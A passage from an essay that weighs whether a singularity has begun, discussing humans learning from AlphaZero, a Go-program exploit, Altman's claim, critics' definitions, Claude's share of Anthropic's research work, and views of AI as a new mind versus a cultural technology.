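Four top grandmasters solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The team had also discarded concepts that were hard to teach, so although the experiment is evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered, it cannot show that they could learn all of it.

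In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. Another program had found that the Go program often failed to detect a ring of stones slowly closing around one of its large groups. Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and played without a computer's help, though he could not have beaten the program at ordinary Go.

These results count against Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, since goldfish do not improve by studying people. They also fit Hanson's view that creatures with language can learn almost any concept. They are weaker evidence against Nagel's comparison of people with permanent nine-year-olds, who could also learn a good deal from adults without ever mastering relativity. The best human players still have no realistic chance in an ordinary match against the best programs. They know many of the programs' ideas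 but cannot consider as many possibilities during a game.

People can also learn from machines unusually easily in chess and Go, because the rules never change and a player who doubts a move can use a program to check what happens after every reply. Someone studying a superhuman plan for an economy could not practice this way. None of this work tests whether a person can imagine being AlphaZero, if AlphaZero has any experience to imagine.

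### Whether the singularity has begun

On 25 July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Whether that is true depends on which criterion he means. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the take-off had started, but that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different. People would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, though he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear.

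Someone who thinks a singularity requires humans to change would say that Altman is describing a rich and surprising decade, not a singularity, because people in it still love their families and swim in lakes. Whether that decade fits Ulam's phrase depends on whether "human affairs" means family life or the way people work, govern and do science.

Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney, in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, reject the claim for other reasons. They say that in a singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and that present AI does neither. They attribute this definition to Vinge, whose own was broader.

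Riemer and Peter point out that a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. The model learns nothing from what it does afterwards, and people have to start a new training run to make a better one. But Good's loop only requires machines to design better machines, and a model can help design its successor without changing itself. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, partly from its own models' ratings, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so the loop isn't closed, but it is much closer to closed than Riemer and Peter's article suggests.

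Their other argument is that no single ladder of intelligence exists. AI far exceeds people at some tasks, they write, while being "hopeless at others any child can do". AI's advantage at some tasks has become more obvious since July. Its abilities are still uneven, but "hopeless" is now too strong a word for its weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

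Riemer and Peter are probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but this isn't enough to support their conclusion. If machines surpassed people at mathematics, then at engineering, and then at running companies, human affairs could change completely even if nobody combined these abilities into one score. For now, no machine meets Good's standard of surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

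They also say that a model has no body, no needs and no goals except those that people give it, but they accept that AI is reshaping how people work. If they are right about models, and AI went on to reshape everything else, a singularity would have happened without any new minds, human or artificial. That would be a problem for both versions of the altered-mind view.

### A new mind or a new use of old minds

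In *The Earthling's secret weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that AIs with enormous processing power but no culture would be unlikely to outdo humanity intellectually, because people owe their success as a species to cumulative culture. Put crudely, a brilliant person who grew up alone on an island would not invent calculus. Levy thought AIs could have culture too. But groups reason better when their members think differently, so he expected such AIs to have a reason to keep people flourishing.

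AlphaZero is a counterexample to the first part of Levy's argument, at least in chess, where it surpassed centuries of human play without studying human games. Board games suit this kind of learning because the rules determine the winner. Mathematics fits Levy's argument better. The Riemann proof uses many published theorems, and Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, notes that AI tools learned from theories that mathematicians had built and rebuilt over centuries.

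The reassuring part of Levy's argument is weaker. AIs that needed different points of view could perhaps get them from other AIs with different training, which might be cheaper than consulting people. Valuing human contributions also doesn't require valuing every human, since a few thousand people might supply all the useful variety.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the sociologist James Evans and Cosma Shalizi go further in a 2025 article in *Science*. They argue that we should think of large AI models as "cultural and social technologies", like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and not as minds. (Shalizi had argued fifteen years earlier that the singularity was the industrial revolution.) A language model, on their account, condenses an immense amount of human writing into something people can question, much as a market price condenses what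 thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Someone who asks a model how to treat a burn is learning from other people, as a reader does in a library.

This explains much about chatbots, including why they know so much that no single person knows. It fits the 2026 results less well, because a library doesn't suggest a chain of theta lifts that none of its authors had thought of. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and says that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that print also led to discoveries by bringing distant ideas together, but a person still had to make the connection, which a machine did here.

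One reading treats AI as a cultural change, so if AI transforms human life, it will be an example for the cultural view. Vinge treats a sufficiently capable AI as a new kind of mind, which would satisfy the broad altered-mind view. Neither reading involves the change in humans that the stricter view requires.

The two readings differ on what would happen if people stopped contributing. A technology that only passes on human culture would run out of new material, while a new kind of mind would keep making discoveries. AlphaZero kept improving at chess without learning from human games. A machine may be able to do the same in mathematics, because Lean can confirm a proof without a human judge. But a machine working alone would also have to choose its own problems, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a problem people have cared about since 1859.
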